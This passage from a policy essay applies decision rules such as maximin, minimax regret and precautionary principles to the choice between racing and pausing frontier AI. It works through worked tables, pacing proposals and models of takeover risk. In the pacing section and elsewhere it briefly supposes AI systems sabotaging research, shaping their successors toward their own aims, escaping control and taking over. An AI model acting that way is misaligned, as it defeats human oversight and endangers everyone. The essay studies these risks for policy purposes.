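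Defenders of minimax regret answer that a choice can reasonably depend on what else was possible. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines when only one is left. The guest is not confused, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Regret depends on the alternatives in a similar way. If the best available policy would have saved 50 points in the hard world, a government that raced there lost 50. If another available policy would have saved 90, the government lost 90, and it seems fair to hold that against the decision.

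Takashi Hayashi in 2008 and Jörg Stoye in 2011 derived regret-based choice from axioms, basic conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. They replaced Chernoff's requirement with a weaker one, that options which are not the best in any state must not affect the choice. Dismantle is the best option in the hard world, so the weaker requirement allows it to affect the choice.

Maximin meets Chernoff's requirement but has a different problem. Also in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor considered what happens when someone adds the same amount to every entry in one column. Suppose that in the hard world a windfall worth 60 arrives whatever the government does. Race is then worth 100 and 60, and Pause is worth 20 and 110. Maximin now compares 60 with 20 and switches from pausing to racing, although the windfall is the same under either policy. Minimax regret gives the same verdict as before,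 because the difference between the options in the hard world is still 50. Milnor showed that a rule which meets Chernoff's requirement, ignores such windfalls, and satisfies a few milder conditions has to treat all the states as equally probable. So anyone who refuses to use probabilities has to accept a rule that either violates Chernoff's requirement or can change its verdict because of an irrelevant windfall.

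The defence is convincing only if the government could have chosen dismantling. If Congress would never allow dismantling, nobody can blame a president for the 90 points it might have saved, and it does not belong on the list. A government that follows minimax regret therefore needs a standard for feasibility, even for policies it does not intend to adopt.

### What a middle option has to achieve

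Most proposals in the current debate lie between Race and Pause. Suppose the government can choose a staged slowdown, in which developers move to a more capable system only after outside checks on the current one. This gives up some of the lead and delays the benefits, so it is worth 70 in the easy world. In the hard world, the checks catch many failures but not all, so the slowdown is worth 40. The table leaves Dismantle out.

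| | Easy world | Hard world | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pause | 20 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Staged slowdown | 70 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Both rules choose the slowdown. With Dismantle back on the list, its largest regret rises to 50, which is still the smallest.

Let a middle option be worth $x$ in the easy world and $y$ in the hard one. Maximin recommends it if its worst result is better than Pause's 20:

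$$\min(x, y) > 20.$$

Minimax regret recommends it if its largest regret is smaller than Race's 50:

$$\max(100 - x,\; 50 - y) < 50, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x > 50 \text{ and } y > 0.$$

The second condition assumes that $x$ is at most 100 and $y$ at most 50, so the new option does not raise the best result in either column. An option with $y$ above 50 increases the regret from racing and can pass with a lower $x$. If $y$ is 70, $x$ only has to exceed 30.

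An option worth 60 in the easy world and 10 in the hard one satisfies minimax regret but not maximin, because it does too little to prevent takeover. An option worth 30 in both worlds satisfies maximin but not minimax regret, because it gives up too much of the lead. To satisfy both rules, an option must be worth more than 50 in the easy world and more than 20 in the hard one.

### Lotteries and divided allocations

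A government can also create a middle option by choosing between Race and Pause at random. If it races with probability $q$, its expected value is $20 + 80q$ in the easy world and $50 - 50q$ in the hard one. Under maximin, it chooses $q = 3/13$ (about 23%), where the two are equal, and expects 38.5 in either world. Its regret is $80(1-q)$ in the easy world and $50q$ in the hard one. Under minimax regret, it chooses $q = 8/13$ (about 62%), where these are equal, and its largest regret is 30.8. The staged slowdown is still slightly better under both rules, with a worst-case value of 40 against 38.5 and a largest regret of 30 against 30.8.

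The weakness of a lottery is that its score averages over a draw that happens only once. After the draw, the government either races or pauses. If it races and the world is hard, the result is takeover for everyone. Judged by its possible outcomes instead of its average, the lottery has a worst result of 0, the same as Race, and a largest regret of 80, the same as Pause.

Manski has proposed an arrangement with the same arithmetic but no random draw. A health authority that does not know which of two treatments is better can give each to some of the patients. This avoids giving every patient the worse treatment, and the authority learns from the results. When each treatment is better in one possible state, minimax regret always recommends dividing the patients.

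The method works because one patient's bad result does not spread to the others, and AI lacks that property. If the government let 62% of its companies race and made the rest pause, the formula would give the hard world 19 points, but its value would be close to 0 because one company's escaped AI would mean a takeover for everyone. Dividing computing power between building stronger models and making them safer is more promising, and most actual proposals do this in some form.

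### The pacing proposals

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways in which the US government could slow its own companies:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results companies must publish
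- a rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier
- a limit on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by independent assessors with inside access

The group treats the temporary pause as a stopgap and regards the risk limit as the best of the four policies if regulators carry it out well. Inspectors can hardly tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, but under the requirement to publish, a company gains little by disguising the stronger-model research as safety work. The nine-month rule delays the point at which an AI can sabotage research or shape its successor to its own aims. The risk limit depends on the assessors' judgement, and the group warns that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates and that a malicious government could use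 them against a company it disliked. It also notes that a 1% limit is lax compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Companies would have to assess the risk of a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a model much more capable than its predecessors to help build the next ones, except for safety work. Regulators could stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Amodei gives no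 values for the thresholds.

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait than the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its promise not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training, and calls it wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI improves itself without human help. The waits would then total twelve weeks under Anthropic's promise and twelve to eighteen months under the law. The AI Futures Project estimates that a leader that halted would have a year before its rival caught up, so the law's waits would add up to at least that long. The actual delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with older models while they waited.

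Whether such proposals are worth more than 50 in the easy world depends mainly on how likely they are to lose the lead. Suppose a slowdown is worth close to 100 if it keeps the lead and 20 if it loses it. It is then worth more than 50 as long as the chance of losing the lead is below about 62.5%. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and that a slower American frontier would also slow China, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. And because American companies cannot yet protect their systems from a determined state, China might obtain the winning system soon after a full-speed race. If so, Race is worth less than 100 in the easy world, and the value a slowdown must exceed falls by the same amount.

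In the hard world, a policy must prevent enough takeovers to meet the standard of 20. As an illustration, the group puts the risk of takeover at 75% for a full-speed race and about 40% under a risk limit that keeps the United States ahead of China. These figures can be roughly converted to the table's values if we assume that all the risk lies in the hard world, that racing there always fails, and that surviving it is worth 90. The risk limit then prevents takeover in 47% of hard worlds, for a value of about 42. Meeting the standard requires preventing at least 22%, which means cutting the total risk from 75% to about 58% or less.

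### Gan's test of two promises

Gan examines how far a government could promise limits on both risk and delay. His model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and a laboratory uses half its computing power for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. A laboratory's computing power doubles every six months.

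The danger in any month is a hazard rate, the chance per month of losing control given that it has not happened yet:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model and $\dot F$ is how fast it rises. $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which builds up while the model is in use. $k(F)\dot F$ is the danger of moving to a stronger model. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers, and adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard. If the hazard adds up to $H$ over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

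The government makes two promises. Under the ceiling, the hazard will never exceed about 4.9% a month, or roughly 1.6% for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, a limit chosen because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan asks whether both promises hold at every productivity of safety research that the government cannot rule out. This is a form of maximin in which the productivity of research is the unknown state, and the answer depends on the lowest productivity that the government cannot rule out.

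Without safety knowledge, the last and most capable model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. In Gan's main scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in that scenario, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

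Gan shows that a productivity of 69% is enough for the policy described earlier, which puts safety research first, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and gives up 13% of five years' services. After a year of safety research the laboratory has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of it to reproduce research that would have taken half of its computing power a year earlier. It puts the rest into safety. At the scenario's productivity the risk is 2%. The version with 7.5 months of initial research gives up less, but it keeps both promises only if research is at least as productive as in the scenario. Between 57% and 69%, nobody has shown whether any policy can keep both.

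Under the same rough translation, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% prevents takeover in 89% of hard worlds, for a value of about 80. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a less demanding option. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and the laboratory uses the computing power for safety research, most of it early on. The risk falls only from 75% to 51%, for a value of about 29, but every new capability arrives on time, so the leader keeps its whole lead.

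The form of the rule also matters. Fixed shares of computing power set the dates in advance, but the risk varies with how productive safety research turns out to be, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk and the delay varies. Holding to the ceiling takes 25 months of delay at half the scenario's productivity and 52 at a quarter. A government would therefore prefer fixed shares if it fears the easy world more and a ceiling if it fears the hard world more.

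Some slowdowns could make things worse. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development only keeps dangerous models in use for longer. In that case, Gan finds that minimum shares of computing power raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule against using recent models for research raises it by 16.8 points. A government that includes this case among its possible worlds cannot assume that a slowdown is always worth more than 0 in the hard world.

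All of these results depend on the 75% and the 40%, which the AI Futures Project offered as examples. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the gap between them by assuming that the risk limit works like a 12-month pause. He also cites much lower estimates of the danger. A forecasting group gave 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and the median AI researcher in surveys gave 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk leaves his 57% and 69% unchanged, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. In the model, the rival appears only as the deadline, and the laboratory always obeys.

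### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a worst-case result on how to design a slowdown. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot reverse the decision. It learns about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares too much about the gains or too little about the harm to others. The regulator can tax the firm, cap its scaling, or do both.

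An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the scale of the technology that changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap to follow the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself. There is a proof that no other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst combination of what the firm might know and what it might want.

If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than control the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. It is harder to show that a better-informed firm never makes the result worse. A firm under the cap wants to scale up at least as much as the regulator does. It stays below the cap only to keep the option of stopping if the news is bad, and that caution also benefits society.

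A speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator has no reason to abandon halfway, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. The others impose the same cap but add payments that push the firm towards it. Once the firm has started, the regulator does better to drop the payments, so that the firm can stop early if it gets bad news. This matters for elected governments, because their successors may not keep their promises.

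The result supports rules such as Amodei's waiting period, particularly if an agency can lengthen the wait when the evidence gets worse. But the worst case in the proof covers only the firm's knowledge and motives. The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, and a government under deep uncertainty has no such probability. The model also includes no rival, so the only downside of waiting is delay.

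### What a company, a state and a coalition can choose

A company has few policies to choose from. It can admit evaluators, hold back its own models and spend more on safety, but it cannot choose Pause as the table defines it, because its competitors carry on. Anthropic has postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it describes these steps as experiments. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

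The US government could choose Pause or any of the domestic proposals. The AI Futures Project believes the government could impose them with almost no preparation, although some might require Congress to act. The project's members disagree about whether to slow down hard now or wait until AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Representative Casar wants a stronger option, and in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) he renewed his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A slowdown that the government can enforce alone would gain about a year at most, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

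A joint pause needs at least one other government to take part. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" to refer to an American pause that China does not follow. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

The signs from the American and Chinese governments are discouraging. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump had already refused to slow down. The two countries have opened a dialogue on AI and plan a hotline for AI incidents, but neither measure limits what anyone may build. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank,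 recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

Verification is the main technical obstacle. Within one country, auditors inside each company and legal penalties may be enough. Against a foreign state, the AI Futures Project wants checks built into the hardware, such as devices that monitor data centres' network traffic and chips modified to run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would also have to find undeclared data centres. Without this preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to reassure the other. If an agreement collapsed after both sides had spent years accumulating unused computing power, development could restart very fast. To deter that, the group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", the closest proposal in the current debate to Dismantle.

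Preparing verification therefore adds a joint pause to the list of options. Suppose a joint pause is worth 80 in the easy world and, because it could last for many years, 90 in the hard one. Both rules choose it if it is available. Its presence also makes minimax regret rank Pause above Race, because the largest regret is 80 for Pause and 90 for Race. If the talks fail and a joint pause is no longer possible, that ranking reverses, and a government that follows minimax regret races, while one that follows maximin pauses alone. So a rival that refuses a joint pause can expect a race if the leader follows minimax regret, but can move ahead while the leader pauses if it follows maximin.

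## When a worst-case rule is a reasonable choice

Few defenders of maximin recommend it for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls, who made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would choose by maximin, because their situation meets three conditions:

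- The choosers cannot put reliable probabilities on the results.
- They care little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options they reject have results that "one can hardly accept".

Rawls thought the case for maximin is clearest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In his example, one option either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the second option makes sense, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner thought climate change also met the conditions, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but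 manageable. He added that the threats must be realistic, so that far-fetched fears do not drive policy.

### The conditions applied to both sides

A worst-case argument for pausing uses the values in the original example, 20 for rival dominance and 0 for takeover, while one for racing must value rival dominance below takeover, for instance at −40.

| Condition | Argument for pausing | Argument for racing |
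|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Holds: nobody can give the chance of a hard world | Holds: nobody can give the chance that the rival gains lasting control |
| Little care for gains above the guaranteed minimum | Fails: the minimum is rival dominance (20), and Race could bring 100 | Fails: the minimum is takeover (0), and Pause could bring 50 |
| The rejected option has results one can hardly accept | Holds: takeover | Holds: rival dominance |

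People often apply the first condition to only one of the dangers. A supporter of racing may call takeover speculative but treat China's response to an American pause as certain, and a supporter of pausing may do the opposite. People also disagree about how often governments lack probabilities. The condition may not be necessary, either. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse results even when their probabilities are known. It defends risk-avoidance as the better basis for precaution.

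The second condition is the hardest for supporters of a pause to meet. Gardiner's cautious chooser ends up with $50 or a sore wrist. A government that pauses alone can only be sure that it will do no worse than living under a dominant rival. To meet the condition, it would have to care little about the difference between that outcome and winning, but anyone who expects large benefits from AI, as Amodei and Bostrom do, cares a great deal about that difference.

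Racing fails the condition even more clearly. It guarantees nothing better than takeover, so to meet the condition a government would have to care little about avoiding takeover. A supporter of racing can answer that a pause would not prevent takeover, because the rival would continue and lose control of its own AI. If so, Race dominates Pause, and the government doesn't need maximin to choose between them.

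The third condition holds for both arguments, because each side can point to an intolerable result of the other's policy. In Gardiner's example only one option has such a result, but when both do, the conditions do not favour either.

Rawls's reasoning comes much closer to favouring a long pause agreed with the rival than to favouring stopping alone. The example valued the joint pause at 80 in the easy world and 90 in the hard one, so it guarantees at least 80. Race could add at most 20 to that, and it could end in takeover.

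Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also applies to both dangers. No AI has taken over, and no state has used obedient AI to rule others permanently, so a government that treats one danger as realistic and dismisses the other needs a reason. Judgements about which threats are realistic can look wrong later. Gardiner counted genetically modified crops among the clearest cases for precaution, and the political theorist Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein now thinks both examples look badly out of date.

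Caution can be reasonable even when Rawls's conditions are not met. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, disputes that his principle captures people's intuitions about precaution and offers the varied precautionary practices of navigation as a better guide. A government could have good reasons to slow down that do not fit Gardiner's principle.

### Triviality and infinite risk aversion

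Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin in regulation. He first answers the weakest objection, that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial because people should obviously pay a dollar to remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe. He replies that real disputes are rarely like this. Following maximin on climate change would mean much higher energy prices, and probably more unemployment and poverty. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. So anyone who wants to use maximin in such disputes has to relax Rawls's second condition.

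The example table shows why the objection has some force. If the rival would govern so mildly that rival dominance is worth 95, a mistaken pause has a regret of 5 and a mistaken race has a regret of 50. Rawls's second condition then holds, but minimax regret also recommends pausing, so maximin adds little.

In the 1970s, the economists Kenneth Arrow, Richard Musgrave and John Harsanyi raised a more serious objection, that people would choose by maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Musgrave thought this unlikely, because people may accept a lower guaranteed minimum for a chance at larger gains.

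Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, and the worst result of staying is a poor job. Maximin therefore requires staying, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi concluded that the rule violates a requirement of continuity, because it makes conduct depend entirely on an unfavourable event no matter how small its probability. In the example table, if the chance of a hard world were one in a million, Race would have an expected value of 99.9999 and Pause just over 20, yet maximin would still recommend pausing.

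Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people know the probabilities, which maximin's defenders deny. The New Yorker in the example knows that crashes are rare. Someone who guards against the worst case without any probabilities has not shown infinite risk aversion, because risk aversion is an attitude toward known odds. Sunstein grants that the objection regains some force when the uncertainty is limited, for instance if a regulator knows that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%. His two remaining objections concern whether people ever truly lack probabilities.

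The comparison with AI also fails because Harsanyi assumed that the New Yorker had no chance of dying soon from any other cause, so staying at home was safe. A government that pauses has no such guarantee if its rival may press on, like a New Yorker who could also die at home. Maximin then ranks pausing and racing equally, and the objection that it is too cautious no longer applies.

Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where its choice has nearly as high an expected value as the best option. The mild-rival case fits this description. With rival dominance set at 95, Pause has a higher expected value than Race whenever the chance of a hard world is above about 9%.

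### What a worst-case rule gives up

Sunstein worries about the cost of following maximin. He imagines a society that faces many hazards with catastrophic results and unknown probabilities, and as many others that are bad or extremely bad, some with a 90% chance of happening. It can remove any hazard, but only at a high price. If it follows maximin, it spends its money on the catastrophic hazards first, and after removing even one it may have nothing left to prevent the harms that are almost certain to happen.

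In the AI case, the scarce resource is the lead over the rival. A government that pauses alone uses up its lead to protect against takeover. It then has no lead left to protect against the rival's dominance, or to allow a second pause later, when researchers might learn more from it. A government that races keeps its lead but gains no time for safety research.

Sunstein therefore replaces Rawls's second condition with two questions: how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by following maximin. In his example, the first option has a best result of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best result of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin recommends the first. If 15 is much better than 10 and the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters, that advice is not compelling. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes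 much more attractive.

This example works only if the numbers are something like sums of money, whose importance can vary. If they instead measured how much each outcome matters, a matter of life and death would already appear as a large gap, say −5 against −60. Subtraction would then answer Sunstein's questions. The first option gives up 5 in the best case and gains 55 in the worst case, so it is the better choice. With the original −6, it gives up 5 in the best case and gains only 1 in the worst.

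The same subtraction applies to Race and Pause. Pause's best result is 50 points below Race's best, and its worst result is 20 points above Race's worst. A government that gives these gaps equal weight will race. The same two gaps decide the choice under minimax regret. So with two options and two states, a government that answers Sunstein's questions with numbers and weighs both gaps equally follows minimax regret, although he presents the questions as a guide to when maximin makes sense. He asks only for rough answers, and he admits that the method fails if people cannot say even roughly how much worse one result is than another.

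Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following the rule does not bring extremely large losses. In the example, a pause by one country does not meet the last two conditions, because it gives up half of the best result and could lose 80 points. The staged slowdown does better, because it raises the worst result from 0 to 40 and never loses more than 30 points compared with racing.

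In the opposite case, where two options have roughly equal worst results but one has a far better best result, he recommends maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible result. Someone who thinks takeover and rival dominance are about equally bad, and expects enormous benefits from winning, can use this argument to support racing.

Sunstein thinks strong protective measures against unknown risks of catastrophe, including those from AI, are reasonable when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That is easier to accept when the result is lost growth than when it may be subjection to another state. Sunstein weighs the benefits that regulating AI would forgo, but not the danger from a rival state.

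### Farber's alternatives for regulators

The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed other methods for American agencies that must regulate without probabilities. His *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022) includes runaway AI among its examples of catastrophes with no precedent. Federal guidance from 2003 told agencies to present several scenarios in such cases, but not how to construct them or use the results. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool" where precaution is very expensive.

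The method he finds most practical is α-maxmin, a weighted average of an option's worst and best results. In its simplest form, the value of option $c$ is

$$V(c) = \alpha \min_{s} w(c,s) + (1-\alpha)\max_{s} w(c,s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. At $\alpha = 1$ the method is maximin, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is maximax.

| Option | Worst | Best | Value at α = 0.3 | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 0.8 |
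|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Pause | 20 | 50 | 41 | 35 | 26 |
| Staged slowdown | 40 | 70 | 61 | 55 | 46 |

Pause beats Race only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.71. If winning is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to about 0.98, so a government that expects huge benefits from AI would have to be almost completely pessimistic to pause alone. The staged slowdown beats Race once $\alpha$ is above about 0.43, and it beats Pause at every value of $\alpha$. If rival dominance is worth −40, Race also beats Pause at every value, so a government using this method still has to decide which catastrophe is worse.

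Farber likes α-maxmin because it needs only simple arithmetic and makes the value judgement explicit. Officials must state the best plausible result, the worst result worth considering, and how pessimistic to be. Voters and legislators can then challenge each answer. The rule's weakness is that it ignores every result between the two extremes. Farber also mentions a variant that adds the expected value of the better-understood results in the middle, but it requires probabilities for them.

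Robust decision making, developed at the research organisation RAND, takes more work. Analysts run a computer model of each policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions under which the policy fails, redesign it to cope with them, and repeat. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well across many futures. In the AI example, Race fails in every hard world and Pause fails in the easy world where the rival always races. The analysts would look for a policy without either weakness, such as a slowdown that the government can reverse if the rival gets close. Every policy the leader could carry out alone would still be vulnerable to a hard world in which the rival never stops, which is a reason to work on verifying an agreement.

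Farber also describes safe minimum standards, under which a regulator discards any strategy it knows is dangerous and chooses among the rest. If the standard in the example is 30, the government discards both Race, with a worst result of 0, and Pause, with a worst result of 20, and keeps the staged slowdown. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most people, when asked how to distribute income, chose a similar rule, raising the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. However, no AI policy meets the standard if the list includes a hard world in which the rival always races.

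Farber's methods assume one regulator facing an uncertain world. He does not consider a rival state, though α-maxmin does account for the benefits lost through precaution.

### Precaution applied to AI

Lawyers use the term precautionary principle for rules of different strength. Farber describes three that Sunstein proposed for catastrophes. The weakest requires regulators to take even very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger one adds a margin of safety whose size depends on its cost, much like insurance. The strongest requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Applied to AI, the weakest rule only requires regulators to consider takeover and rival dominance, the insurance rule fits a slowdown, and the strongest is close to maximin.

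The most developed legal argument is in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Druzin and colleagues start from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Courts and treaties have since extended the idea to public health, and they conclude that it is now a general principle of international law.

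Druzin and colleagues then connect precaution to the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must protect people from dangerous activities, such as a waste site near homes, even before harm occurs. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats to life. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must create laws to license and supervise AI developers, and suggest that developers should have to prove their systems safe. Both steps are open to challenge. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers still disputed whether precaution was a general principle, and the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to shift the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills.

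Critics of AI regulation reply that AI's benefits are certain and its existential dangers speculative. Druzin and colleagues answer that the law requires cost-effectiveness, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, but does not require weighing that protection against everything given up for it. This in effect drops Rawls's second condition, which would be a serious gap in a case for stopping alone.

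Druzin and colleagues discuss rivalry between states only as a reason for common rules, since no state can safely stop racing by itself. They do not weigh the danger that a rival state wins. Their legal basis also makes that danger hard to see, because the right to life covers extinction directly but covers life under a foreign tyranny only so far as the tyrant kills people. The duty would bind both China and the United States, so the argument supports joint regulation but gives little guidance to a leader whose rival ignores the duty.

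In *The precautionary principle*, the philosopher Katie Steele gives precaution a more modest role, as guidance for setting up a decision. Decision-makers should compare an action with its feasible alternatives and consider all its potential results, including scientifically uncertain ones. On this view, a government would be careless to leave AI takeover out of its decision table because nobody has proved it possible, and equally careless to leave out dominance by a rival.

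A further problem, raised by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, is that politicians who reflect on the precautionary principle may find that it does not require an AI ban or even permit one. She was replying to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who counted a ban among the ways humanity might survive powerful AI and thought a serious accident more likely than careful reflection to bring one about. Vredenburgh agrees with them that an accident is more likely to do so.

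Her reason, which draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, is that the verdict depends on whether a government judges each decision separately or all of them together. Suppose precaution applies when the risk of extinction exceeds 1%, and each new generation of AI adds a risk of 0.5%. Each generation falls below the threshold, but a hundred of them together carry a risk of about 39%. The principle doesn't determine which calculation is right. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to decide, and she doubts that politicians will consider the long term, given the record on climate change.

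The same difficulty arises with a rival state, which Vredenburgh does not consider. A two-week delay barely reduces a country's lead, so a government that judges each delay separately could approve every one. Thirteen such delays would take six months, about the whole lead that the AI Futures Project attributes to the United States. Judging each step separately can therefore lead a government to underestimate both the risk from new models and the risk of losing its lead. If it adds up only one of these risks, it biases the choice between pausing and racing.

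## Whether the rules can do without probabilities

A precautionary threshold, such as a 1% risk of extinction, helps only a government that can estimate the risk. Maximin and minimax regret appeal to governments that think they cannot estimate it. One way to test whether these rules avoid probabilities is to ask how likely the hard world would have to be to justify each choice they recommend.

### The break-even probability

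Let $p$ again be the probability of the hard world. In the easy world, pausing loses $W - D$ compared with racing. In the hard world it gains $B - T$. The two options have the same expected value when

$$(W-D)(1-p) = (B-T)\,p,$$

and solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability

$$p^* = \frac{W-D}{(W-D)+(B-T)} = \frac{80}{80+50} \approx 0.62.$$

Pause has a higher expected value than Race if the probability of the hard world is above a certain threshold, and a lower one if it is below. The threshold depends on the loss from a mistaken pause and the loss from a mistaken race, the same two numbers that minimax regret compares.

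| Case | Cost of a mistaken pause | Cost of a mistaken race | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Winning worth 1,000 | 980 | 50 | 95% |
| Rival dominance worth 60 | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| Takeover worth −1,000 | 80 | 1,050 | 7% |
| Staged slowdown in place of Pause | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Joint pause in place of Pause | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Years of life, rival shares its medicine | 34 | 1,240 | 3% |
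| Years of life, rival withholds it | 1,360 | 1,240 | 52% |

The break-even probability ranges from 3% to 95% across these cases, so someone who says that a 10% or a 50% risk justifies a pause is also making a claim about values. At $p = 10\%$, a government should pause only if a mistaken race is more than nine times as bad as a mistaken pause. At 25%, it must be more than three times as bad.

### Minimax regret and even odds

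With two options and two states, and neither option dominating, minimax regret always gives the same advice as expected value with $p$ set at one half. The proof is short. At even odds, Race is worth $(W+T)/2$ and Pause is worth $(D+B)/2$, so Pause is better when

$$D + B > W + T.$$

Subtracting $D$ and $T$ from both sides gives $B - T > W - D$, the condition under which minimax regret recommends pausing.

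A government that minimises regret and refuses to estimate $p$ behaves exactly like one that sets $p$ to 1/2. Some decision theorists do recommend even odds when nothing favours one state over another, under what they call the principle of insufficient reason. Critics call this arbitrary, because having no reason to think one state likelier is not a reason to think the two equally likely. A critic who still follows minimax regret has to explain why its advice is sound if the assumption of even odds is not. One possible answer is that the rule is justified because it limits the harm any mistake can do.

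Minimax regret also stops matching even odds when there are more worlds. Suppose the government again splits the hard world in two without changing the values. If each of the three worlds has a probability of one third, Race is worth about 33 and Pause is worth 40, so the principle of insufficient reason now favours pausing. Minimax regret still favours racing. With two options and any number of worlds, it puts half the weight on the world where pausing loses most, half on the world where racing loses most, and none on the others.

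Maximin's recommendations do not correspond to any fixed probability. In the original example it recommends Pause, which has the higher expected value only if $p$ is above 62%. If winning is worth 1,000, maximin still recommends Pause, but the threshold rises to 95%. If rival dominance is worth −1 and the time gained by a pause is worth 10,000, maximin recommends Race, which has the higher expected value only if $p$ is below 1%.

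### What happens with a third option

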